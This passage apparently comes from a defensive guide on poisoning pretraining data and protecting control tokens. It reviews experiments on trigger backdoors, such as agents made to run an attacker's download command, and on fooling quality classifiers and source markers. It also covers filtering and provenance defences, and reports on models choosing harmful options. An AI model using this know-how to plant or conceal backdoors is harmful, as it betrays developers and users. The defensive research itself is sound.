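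Rewriting therefore removes most odd-looking triggers but leaves much ordinary-sounding prose. It was not tested on a trigger that looks like normal text, such as a file path, which a careful paraphrase may well keep.

Searching the corpus for suspicious strings also has limits. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, 2026) describes an indirect method in which a model learned a secret from less than 0.005% of its training tokens, even though the secret never appeared in the training text.

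### How much text a trigger needs

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each with some normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The models generally got about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

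A fixed number of documents is a very different requirement from a fixed percentage of the corpus. The share of training text that an attacker controls is

share = n·ℓ/T

where n is the number of poisoned documents, ℓ is their average length in tokens and T is the size of the corpus in tokens. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in all. That was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If an attack needed a fixed share, a larger corpus would protect the developer. To fill 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, an attacker would have to place about 6 million documents of this length. If 250 are enough whatever the size, a larger corpus only gives the attacker more places to put them.

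Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the extra clean text in their training data. The trigger's rarity probably also helps the association persist. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to correct the association.

The researchers also tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly faded. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but with only three such runs, they could not tell why.

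Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach because the model only has to stop writing sensibly, whereas a useful attack usually requires it to do one particular thing in the right circumstances. Souly and colleagues also measured these models before any post-training. They told Fortune (2025) that gibberish was a harmless example, unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models.

A harder behaviour seems to need more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues tried to make a command-line agent, which types commands on a user's computer, download and run an attacker's program. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs, even with 32 attempts per request. In three runs with 2,500 documents on smaller models, it succeeded on at most 0.1% of requests. Each document was only about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them contain about an eighth as much text as the 250 in the gibberish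 experiments. The comparison is therefore not quite fair, but it shows that 250 documents are not always enough.

It is also unclear whether a constant count applies to this behaviour. With 50,000 documents and a rare trigger, the final success rates were 0.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 20.8% for the 1.7-billion model and 0.8% for the 4-billion model. The larger models had proportionally more clean text. This pattern fits neither a constant count nor a constant share. However, each figure comes from a single run, and in the main experiment, three runs of the 1.7-billion model that differed only in their random seed had final success rates ranging from 0.3% to 9.4%.

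### Which behaviours survive post-training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether clean post-training removes what poisoned pretraining has taught. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison in the form of chats. Then they fine-tuned the models to be helpful and harmless and applied preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The outcome depended on the behaviour:

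| Intended behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers |
| Repeat the private prompt | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Prefer a given product or false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

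Gibberish was also the only behaviour they tested at lower doses, and it still survived clearly when 0.001% of the training tokens were poison.

The failure of the third attack is encouraging, because a trigger that switches off refusals is probably what most developers fear. Safety training works directly against this behaviour because it contains many harmful requests followed by refusals, while nothing in ordinary post-training discourages gibberish after a strange string. But when the trigger was present, the poisoned models still often produced incoherent text instead of a refusal or a useful answer. Zhang and colleagues think their models may have been too weak to learn the intended pattern, in which case a more capable model could learn it.

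Hu and colleagues turned their poisoned models into working agents. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on shell commands and general conversation, applied preference training for safety, and used reinforcement learning on shell tasks. All the data used after pretraining was clean. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poison, averaged over three runs. In the first four columns of figures, a request counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the attacker's command.

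| Trigger | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Final rate per single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday file paths | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Post-training made the backdoor visible. A freshly pretrained model hasn't learned the agent's chat format and seldom writes proper commands, so a developer who tests only at that stage could miss the problem. Ordinary tests of the finished agent would miss it too, because on a standard set of shell tasks without a trigger, the agents never produced the attacker's command and did about as well as agents trained on clean text.

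If every attempt at a request had the same independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed about 44% of the time. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated on certain requests and certain training runs. An attacker with the rare trigger would gain more from trying different requests than from repeating one.

The difference between the two triggers' results partly reflects the test requests. The file-path trigger was tested on requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare string was tested on unrelated shell tasks, and the researchers had removed any that asked for a download or installation. Clean models never wrote the attacker's command in either test, so the poison caused the behaviour. But the 92.7% figure comes from using the file-path trigger in suitable requests, and the same trigger might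 work less often in a request to, say, count the files in a folder.

The previous section's controls on untrusted text would not help against the everyday trigger, because a trusted user's honest request can contain it. Paths that never appeared in the poisoned text worked as well as those that did.

### Why prose worked better than example dialogues

Hu and colleagues wrote their poison in two forms. The first was example dialogues in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The second was ordinary prose, such as manual pages and notes on software changes, that stated the rule as a fact. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the prose led to final success rates of 92.7% with the everyday trigger and 10.5% with the rare one, compared with 3.2% and 0.0% for the dialogues.

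Prose worked better than dialogues, even though the dialogues look more like the situation in which the agent will act. The researchers' explanation is that a dialogue teaches a way of responding, which later training on thousands of clean dialogues replaces, and that prose teaches something closer to a piece of knowledge. Clean post-training shows the agent how to use its tools but never contradicts the false fact, so the agent can still draw on it when choosing a command. The dialogues also used 32 public chat formats, none of which matched the agent's, while prose needs no format.

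This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly. The prose poison also came in 50 styles and the dialogues in only 20, so some of the prose's advantage may come from variety. Dialogues don't always fail, either. Zhang and colleagues used chats in unfamiliar formats as poison, and the simpler behaviours they planted survived.

A filter for stray chat transcripts would therefore miss the more effective form of the attack. Developers could better detect it by searching the whole corpus for obscure commands or addresses that many documents from unrelated sources recommend.

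### Do larger models resist poison better?

The experiments seem to disagree on this. In those of Hu and colleagues, success with the everyday trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues also trained models on poison, and their larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning. But the two designs have little in common:

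| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Write the attacker's command after a trigger | Prefer one company to its rival, with no trigger |
| Model size | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Training text | 100 billion tokens for every size | About 40 tokens per parameter |
| Poison | Varied prose documents | 40 short questions and answers, repeated |
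| Post-training | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
| Final effect at 0.1% poison, smallest to largest model | 13.1% to 92.7% of requests | 7.4 to 2.6 percentage points of added preference |

The most important difference is probably the trigger. An opinion that needs no trigger can affect any answer about the two companies, and fine-tuning on general conversation changes how a model answers such questions. A triggered behaviour does not appear during post-training, because the trigger is never present there, so nothing corrects it. Larger models may be better both at adopting the style of their fine-tuning data and at remembering a rare association from pretraining, in which case both results would be right.

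The form of the poison may also matter. Questions and answers resemble the dialogues that did badly in the agent experiments. When Graf and colleagues removed the question and answer labels, the effect at 1.3 billion parameters disappeared after fine-tuning.

The result is also less clear than it first looks. Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison raised the preference for the attacker's company by about 19 points in models of every size. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of that effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. But with 0.001% poison, the effect after fine-tuning was about the same in the smallest model (1.8 points) and the largest (2.3 points), because the largest started with a larger effect and kept a smaller share of it. The test used only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of a point or two mean little.

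Other studies don't settle whether larger models are more vulnerable. Souly and colleagues found no effect of model size on the gibberish attack. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to leaking their prompts but saw no clear pattern for the other three behaviours. A developer should therefore not count on a model's size as protection against a triggered action. Nor should a developer assume that the rise from 13.1% to 92.7% extends to frontier models, which are hundreds of times larger and usually go through a midtraining stage that these experiments lacked. Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe at that scale, but their forecast is based on only three model sizes.

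### Cases outside the laboratory

There is no confirmed public case of someone planting a trigger in a deployed language model through poisoned web text. The most systematic search is old and covered images. Carlini and colleagues checked two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one, owned by a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

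The reports that circulate are of three kinds:

- **An unexplained trigger.** The security company Lakera relates that users could remove the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4 by typing a certain social media handle. The suggested cause is that the training data contained many jailbreak prompts from X that mentioned it. The source is a post on X and the cause is a guess. If it is correct, people created the trigger by accident, by publishing a lot of similar text. That would still be a useful example, since no one would have had to break into anything.
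- **A reported trade in poisoning.** The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes a covert industry in China that injects false data and backdoors into large models. It identifies no particular model or trigger and offers no technical evidence, so it supports at most the claim that people are trying.
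- **Attacks on later stages.** Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn on Microsoft's security blog that poisoned post-training datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. This attack reaches a developer through files that the developer chooses to download. It deserves its own checks, but it says nothing about whether text on the open web can do the same.

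The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist. A well-made backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses it, and outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data. Even if someone found a trigger, it would be hard to prove that it had been planted. On the other hand, the strongest demonstrations are recent, and an attacker who publishes poisoned text may have to wait a year or more for a model trained on it, with no way to check progress. Most criminals have quicker options, such as putting instructions on a web page that an agent will read today.

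### An estimate for a particular run

The table compares the experiments by converting their doses into the work an attacker would have to do. It uses the survival rates from Graf and colleagues and assumes, for now, that one comment counts as one poisoned document.

| Result | Poisoned documents | Comments to post | Random pages to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger, before post-training, up to 13 billion parameters | 250 | 6,300 | 186,000 |
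| Attacker's command on 1.4% of requests within 32 attempts, rare trigger, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 63,000 | 1.9 million |
| Attacker's command on 92.7% of requests within 32 attempts, everyday trigger, 4 billion parameters | About 500,000 | 12.6 million | 372 million |

The middle row is Hu and colleagues' result at a dose of 0.0005%. It comes from one run, in which the attack succeeded on 14 of about 1,000 requests (1.4%). A run with 20 times as many documents had 8 successes, which the researchers attribute to chance. The success rate per attempt in the middle row was 0.07%. The result shows that so small a dose can affect a finished agent, but an attack with that success rate is hardly dependable.

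The assumption about comments favours the attacker. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens, compared with roughly 200 in the agent experiments and 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. It also sits in the middle of somebody else's page. Nobody has tested whether 250 such comments are enough to plant a trigger. If success depends on the total amount of poisoned text, the first row would require more than 30 times as many comments.

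Besides posting comments, an attacker can publish full-length documents on their own websites or in public code repositories, where the prose that worked best in the agent experiments would look quite normal. The survival rates for comments don't apply to these documents. Half a million documents from a few new domains would be easy to notice, but 2,500 spread over many sites might not be.

Suppose the company with the office assistant doesn't remove comments and trains on a fifth of the pages that pass its filters. An attacker posts 50,000 comments, and 3.95% of them, or about 1,980, pass the filters. A fifth of these, about 400, end up in the training data. That is more than 250, so the company shouldn't rule out a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish, subject to the reservation about length. It is far below any dose that has made an agent reliably take a harmful action. Removing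 comments during text extraction, as Graf and colleagues recommend, would almost entirely prevent poisoning through comments, and the company would lose little unless it particularly wants its model to learn from online discussions.

The weakest part of such an estimate is extrapolating from small experimental models to the company's own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers measure this by planting harmless triggers of their own at several doses and testing them at the end of training. The company might use three different rare strings, each of which makes the model add a particular harmless sentence to its answer, and describe them in 250, 2,500 and 25,000 prose documents respectively. If only the string with 25,000 documents works in the finished assistant, a planted trigger of similar difficulty probably needs thousands of documents in this pipeline. If the string with 250 documents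 works, the company has a strong reason to spend more on cleaning its data.

Safety training doesn't discourage a harmless sentence, so this test may overstate how well a harmful behaviour would survive. The strings also remain in the model as control tokens, so they belong in the inventory, and the company has to keep the documents that describe them out of any dataset it publishes.

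## Protect the process that assigns control tokens

An attacker who gets poisoned text into a marked corpus can try to influence whether that text receives a control token. The office assistant's server sends "Quality: high" with every request, so whatever the model has learned from text marked "high" can affect every answer. An attacker whose pages get that label doesn't need to get a trigger into the model's input, because the server already sends the label.

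The formula for rare text gives the size of this advantage in the ideal case. If 5% of the corpus is marked "high" and all of the attacker's pages get that label, those pages are 20 times as common in the "high" text as in the whole corpus. Deleting everything except the best 5% would concentrate the poison just as much, so on this point marking is worse than using the whole corpus unmarked but no worse than strict filtering.

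No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons a marked corpus and follows the effect to the finished model. Researchers have demonstrated parts of four routes, and the rest is inference.

### Four ways to influence a marker

The crudest way for an attacker to place a control token is to put the marker's characters in a web page. If the tokenizer that prepares the training data turns them into the reserved token, the text after it contributes to the token's meaning. Zhan and colleagues demonstrated this conversion on finished models. Training pipelines may well make the same mistake, but how often they do and how it affects the model are unknown. Document separators, such as the end-of-text token in Carlini's example, are also at risk, because a page that contained one could look like two documents. If the marker is plain text, the attacker can place it without a tokenizer mistake,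 but the page still has the pipeline's own marker at the top. It is unknown which marker would have more influence if the two conflicted.

A page's owner also controls much of its metadata, including the date, the author's name and the domain name. Someone who buys an expired domain can publish under a name that the previous owner made respectable. People who own no domain can post comments on other people's pages. Some comments survived filtering in the simulation by Graf and colleagues, and such comments would presumably carry the host page's source marker.

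Some website owners may willingly serve poisoned text from their domains. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors and is run by an opponent of AI. Website owners can set their servers to send this output to AI crawlers instead of their own pages, and a source marker would then attribute it to the website. By June 2026, the public archive Common Crawl had stored 14 documents from the service's own address, but nothing from the one independent site the researchers checked.

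The purchases, comments and captured pages are real or were simulated on real data, and experiments by Gao and colleagues show that models respond to source markers. This evidence doesn't yet show that an outsider's text changes what an established domain's marker means. A few planted pages would probably make little difference to a domain with a million legitimate pages, but they could determine what the marker means for a domain with only 20.

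The best-documented route is to write text that the classifier misjudges. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information the same. They scored both versions with three public classifiers of educational value. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, and roughly 5% to 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, went from failing to passing. The model rewrote each page only once, without feedback from the classifiers, so an attacker who tried several versions would probably do better.

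Part of the error comes from the language model whose ratings the classifiers imitate. Human annotators rated 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model did. These documents were chosen from those whose scores the rewrite had changed most.

Text can also score well while being wrong. Annotators found a factual, logical or programming error in 68.0% of 322 samples from Poison Fountain. A common quality classifier rated 42.6% of the service's prose good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. Only 0.1% of the prose survived the full pipeline built around that classifier, but another pipeline kept 50.8%. Most removals came from a formatting rule that removed genuine technical documentation even more often. A code-selection pipeline kept 93.6% of the service's code and 95.0% of real code.

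A stronger judge may not solve this. Six language models that looked for the same errors agreed with the human annotators only moderately at best (0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.92. A language model that assigns labels also reads the page in its context, so the page could contain instructions to it, which would be prompt injection aimed at the labeller instead of the finished assistant. Neither study tested this or trained a model on the mislabelled text, so they show how easily a page can get the wrong label but not how that label would affect a model trained on it.

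An attacker can also publish prose that explains what a known marker means. Hu and colleagues gave agents a lasting backdoor by training them on prose that stated a rule, but their corpus had no markers and their trigger had no earlier meaning to overcome. O'Brien and colleagues wrote documents that gave a new reserved token a meaning, but they were acting as the developer and could put the token itself in the text, whereas an outsider can write only its spelling. O'Brien and colleagues also needed a lot of text. Documents totalling 10 million tokens, or about 50,000 documents of the length Hu and colleagues used, had little effect.

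The claim that outsiders' prose could change the meaning of a marker that already precedes millions of documents is therefore only an inference. This seems difficult for a common marker, since every correctly marked document is evidence against the prose. A rare marker, or one that the developer introduces late in training, has fewer such documents to counteract the prose.

### Learned trust in marked sources

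So far a marker has determined which text the model imitates. It may also determine which text the model believes. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages:

1. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and wrote definitions that linked each alias to a name. Every definition contained one of two tags, which were random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the data, and definitions with the other always contradicted them.
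2. They trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. All of these were true, and the data contained no questions about them.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded it for learning more from those definitions.

The researchers then made the tags imperfectly reliable. When a tag indicated the truth 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. A respected source marker would therefore be useful to a poisoner, because the many accurate pages carrying it would make the model more likely to absorb a few false ones.

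The differences were small and the data were artificial, so this is limited evidence about real training runs. The effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, though a small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle also showed it weakly. The effect mostly disappeared when the alias came after the name.

When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model unexpectedly did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. When they merged the two stages, the reliable tag did better than the unreliable one, as expected. It is therefore safer to conclude that a poisoner gains by avoiding an unreliable tag than that a reliable tag is better than none.

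A developer can test this with little extra work by adding harmless planted triggers to the trial. The company with the office assistant could invent three facts that are about equally hard to learn and describe each in the same number of documents. It would mark the documents about one fact "high", mark those about another "low" and leave the rest unmarked. If the finished model answers questions about the "high" fact much more accurately than questions about the other two, the company's labelling process needs more protection. Several facts per group would be better, since some are easier to learn than others.

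### Marking text as false does not cancel it

Marking poison as false or forbidden may not neutralise it, even if models learn less from an unreliable source. In the same experiments, the model still learned something from definitions with the unreliable tag, although they slightly worsened its answers. A side experiment replaced the two tags with "is" and "isn't". The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "isn't" statements when asked whom an alias stood for, but not when asked about details such as the country where the person lived.

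Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure negation neglect, in a paper of that name. Citing this work, O'Brien and colleagues say that models have difficulty learning negated and conditional statements from pretraining-like text, including statements about safety-relevant behaviour. They suggest this may be why their quarantine token worked less well with the largest sets of documents. With enough repetition, the descriptions of bad behaviour may have more effect than the statement that it belongs only in quarantine mode. They did not test this explanation.

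A control token works differently from a written negation, and Korbak and colleagues found that a token marking text as bad can keep much unwanted text out of normal output. Negation neglect is probably a greater problem for facts than for tone. A model that reads a thousand pages recommending an attacker's download address, each marked "false", may still learn the address. The developer should delete text known to be poison and use harm markers only for text the model is meant to learn from.

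### What an accurate classifier leaves behind

Suppose a corpus has 1 billion documents, of which 1% are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly marks 1% of the rest.

| | Marked as harmful | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,500,000 | 500,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmless | 9,900,000 | 980,100,000 | 990,000,000 |
| Total | 19,400,000 | 980,600,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

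The classifier leaves 500,000 harmful documents unmarked, and only 49% of the documents it marks are harmful. Both errors are large because the corpus is big and most of its documents are harmless. The labels are still useful because they reduce the harmful share of the unmarked text from 1% to 0.05%.

A more sensitive setting would miss fewer harmful documents but wrongly mark more harmless ones. If the classifier caught 99% of the harmful documents and wrongly marked 5% of the rest, only 100,000 harmful documents would remain unmarked, but just 17% of the marked documents would be harmful. By the same ideal formula, the harm token would then make harmful text about 17 times more likely instead of 49 times, so it would be less useful to someone who invokes it. However, more innocent subjects would end up under the harm token.

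Maini and colleagues also chose to catch as much harmful text as possible. One model they tried as a judge rated a student's article about robotic sunglasses 4 out of 5 for harm, citing self-harm and radiation, apparently because the article opened with a joke about the end of the world. Another rated kindergarten Christmas worksheets 3 out of 5, citing "illegal activity". An attacker could exploit such errors by writing pages that lead the classifier to mark a rival's name or a political subject as harmful. A model run with the good marker might then avoid that name or subject.

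These rates are a poor guide to how a classifier would handle an attacker's pages. The 95% is an average over harmful documents, most of them written by people who never thought about the classifier, whereas an attacker can keep rewriting a page until it passes. Practicing this beforehand is easy when the classifier is public, like the one from Maini and colleagues and the three that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested.

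Suppose an attacker adds 2,500 harmful pages to the corpus. At the average rate, 125 of them would go unmarked. If rewriting the pages lets 90% go unmarked, 2,250 would. But the classifier's catch rate over the whole corpus would fall only from 95% to 94.98%, a difference no ordinary evaluation would reveal.

Using two classifiers helps if they make different mistakes. Maini and colleagues took the higher harm score from a language model and a smaller classifier, so a harmful page had to fool both to get a low score. For a quality label, the equivalent precaution is to take the lower score. But if each classifier misses 5% of harmful pages, the pair may miss more than 0.25%, because their mistakes can overlap. The three quality classifiers that favoured Wikipedia's style were all built on the same language model, so a page that fools one may well fool the others.

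Long pages are also a problem. That underlying model reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a classifier that scores only the opening of a page misses any harmful text after it. When Maini and colleagues compared classifiers of this kind, they split long texts into pieces and used the highest harm score of any piece. This takes more computation and produces more false alarms, since a longer page is more likely to contain an alarming sentence.

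### Keep outsiders' markers out of the corpus

The pipeline should search incoming text for every marker in the inventory, and for document separators and chat markers, before adding its own. This search has to come after all other conversions, because converting a web page to plain text can decode escaped characters into a marker, and a model that rewrites pages may write one itself. The tokenizer should also encode page text without recognising reserved spellings, as on the server. Finally, the pipeline should check that each training sequence contains exactly the reserved tokens it inserted.

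Filtering out pretraining text that contains the strings for reserved tokens loses little more than some tutorials and source code that mention them legitimately. The filtering is worthwhile even when the tokenizer works correctly, because a model that never sees a token's spelling has less opportunity to learn what it stands for. Filtering out plain-text markers loses more legitimate text, because ordinary pages contain the same strings. A developer can reduce this loss by choosing a marker format that ordinary pages rarely use.

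Keeping marker names unpublished until training ends makes it harder for outsiders to put a marker in a web page or write about it. Waiting only until the main crawl is finished isn't enough, because training may include text collected later. But secrecy prevents outside researchers from commenting on the design in time to change it. Each model should have new marker names, because the next crawl will include papers and forum posts about the last model's markers, and even honest descriptions could affect what a reused marker means.

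Secrecy does not protect against a poisoner who plants their own trigger. The attack Bouaziz describes assumes that the attacker knows the model's architecture and tokenizer, so keeping the tokenizer unpublished might hinder it, but Hu and colleagues did not need to know either.

### Protect the labels

Where possible, the pipeline should assign markers from information that the page's owner cannot set. It can use the date when a crawler first fetched a page instead of the date printed on it, and a reviewed list of sources instead of a site's description of itself. When a domain changes owners, the developer can treat it as a new source. But the crawler's date is less informative than the true publication date, and a reviewed list favours large, well-known sites. Comments on a reliable owner's site may still be unreliable, so the pipeline should handle them separately, either by removing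 them or by giving them their own marker.

People should also check a sample of the labels, but only part of that sample should be random. In the example above, a random sample of 10,000 unmarked documents would contain about five harmful ones, which is enough to notice a badly broken classifier, but it would have only about a 2% chance of including any of the attacker's 2,250 pages. The rest of the sample should be pages more likely to be mislabelled, such as those just above the threshold, those on which two classifiers disagree, and groups of pages from unrelated sites that recommend the same obscure product or command.

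Maini and colleagues propose a report card for each dataset that gives the distribution of harm scores and the frequency of harmful phrases in 14 categories. Comparing report cards is an easy way to notice that a new batch of data differs from earlier ones. It won't reveal a small attack, and the harm scores come from the classifier that may itself be compromised.

A signed record of each marker's origin protects against changes after labelling, including changes by insiders. For every document, the pipeline stores a hash of the text, the source, the time of collection, the classifier's version, its score and the resulting marker. A separate system signs the records in batches, and the training program rejects any document whose text or marker doesn't match. At 200 bytes each, a billion records take up 200 gigabytes, which is small compared with the corpus. The organisational burden is greater,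 because the people who run the labelling must not hold the signing key and every legitimate correction needs a new signature.

A signature shows that nobody has altered a label, but the original label may have been wrong. After an attack, the developer can also use the record to find every document from the same source. A list of known bad texts would not catch all of Poison Fountain's output, because the service generates a new text for each request. *Anti-AI in the Wild* had to trace that output through crawl records instead, and it recommends that developers watch for public announcements of such services.

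The developer can limit how much text any one domain contributes to the corpus and to the text marked with each control token. A low limit for new or little-known domains excludes some useful text, especially from hosting services where thousands of unrelated people publish under one name. Large trusted sources, such as Wikipedia, need higher limits and closer checks.

If each new domain may contribute only 50 documents, an attacker who wants to place 2,500 needs 50 domains, which cost $500 at about $10 each. The limit therefore mainly forces the attacker to spread the documents across more domains. It does little to stop an attacker who posts comments on other people's sites. It also cannot protect a marker that is itself a domain name, because all text under that marker comes from one domain. Merging small domains under a shared marker would solve this, but in the experiments by Gao and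 colleagues, labelling the less common domains "unknown" reduced the gain in training speed.

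## Choose a training design that limits the damage

Accurate labels make a control token work better for the developer and for anyone else who sends it. The developer can reduce what an attacker gains only by making the token unlock less or by not using one. The designs below differ mainly in what an attacker can still access after learning the token or obtaining the weights.

### Keep the text, delete it or add better examples

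Marking makes most sense for text that a model should understand but not imitate, such as fiction and research about AI systems that turn against people. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) argued that a model trained to predict such text is more likely to adopt bad goals itself. Turner wanted to see several remedies compared, including deleting the text, adding more hopeful text, conditional training, and gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from certain text to certain parameters. Deletion is the simplest, but one commenter objected that a model can't help make AI systems safe without knowing how they fail. Conditional training could let the model keep that knowledge but link it to a token that the assistant never receives.

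Another commenter warned that if a special token gives the assistant its good character, a jailbreak that makes the model play the opposite character could release all the bad behaviours together. Turner asked for evidence of such reversals, and the commenter pointed to emergent misalignment. This worry is still a conjecture for tokens of this kind, but the quarantine token described earlier did bring back a broad group of bad behaviours at once.

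*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested deletion and better examples. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of risky situations, each with one good and one bad option. They had generated training documents about situations similar to those in some of the questions, and held back the other questions to see whether the effect carried over. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option before post-training.

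| Training text | Questions with related documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI deleted | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the tokens, and the model in the last row had also read all the ordinary text about dangerous AI. Adding good examples therefore helped much more than deleting bad ones. Many of the added documents describe an AI system that considers the harmful option and rejects it, which a model trained on filtered text hardly ever sees. After the same post-training and with a system message asking for good behaviour, the model with added good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, the model with added good examples scored 4 percentage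 points lower on average across seven capability tests.

The team also tried a special token that appeared only in stories about well-behaved AI systems. In the test prompt, they told the model that it was the character named by the token. This helped somewhat, but less than the documents about specific situations did. The researchers suspect that the long stories contained too few direct descriptions of behaviour, and they regard this kind of training as unfinished.

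Adding good examples doesn't give an attacker a new token to send. But the bad examples are still in the training data, and the main test questions were about an "AI assistant", so they don't show what the model does when someone tells it to play a hostile AI.

The benefit may also be narrow. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a trial on a model similar to o4-mini, using about 340 million tokens of the documents Tice and colleagues published. After reasoning training, the models trained on good and bad documents still differed in the expected direction on the original questions. They scored about the same on most chat tests, and on agent tests neither differed significantly from a model trained without the documents. The trial does not refute Tice and colleagues' result, because it used far less text than their full-length runs and left out safety training,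 but developers should not count on good documents to control an agent.

### Filter documents or single tokens

A control token can't call up harmful material that the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. The strongest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A second version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the keyword filter would have deleted. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in their models, which had 6.9 billion parameters.

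To simulate an attack by someone who has downloaded the weights, they then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had deleted. The filtered models still had less knowledge of that subject than the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also undid those safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

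The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker with that hardware could run it for longer. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text, since the dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. This obstacle would be smaller for an attacker who already has such a dataset.

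Filtering also fails when somebody supplies the missing facts. The researchers gave the models 1,000 questions, each with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. This matters a lot for agents that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could also find the paper. Circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen subjects, made it harder for models to use the supplied text. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

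Filtering training data may remove dangerous knowledge without preventing bad behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* tested earlier models from Maini and colleagues and found that those trained on filtered text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. It suggests that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so deleting them removes it, while rudeness or willingness to help with a crime needs no particular facts. The results of Tice and colleagues fit this explanation, since deletion changed their models' behaviour much less than good examples did. The company with the office assistant could therefore delete dangerous technical material and keep its harm token for insults, where the model benefits from recognising what it should avoid.

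Deleting whole documents also discards harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that a biology filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A news report from Syria that mentions a disease would lose the medical phrases and keep the rest.

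They compared two methods. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also masks the loss, but it replaces the tokens with a placeholder so the model never sees them. The placeholder is a reserved token and belongs in the inventory, although the model should have learned little behavior that an attacker could trigger with it.

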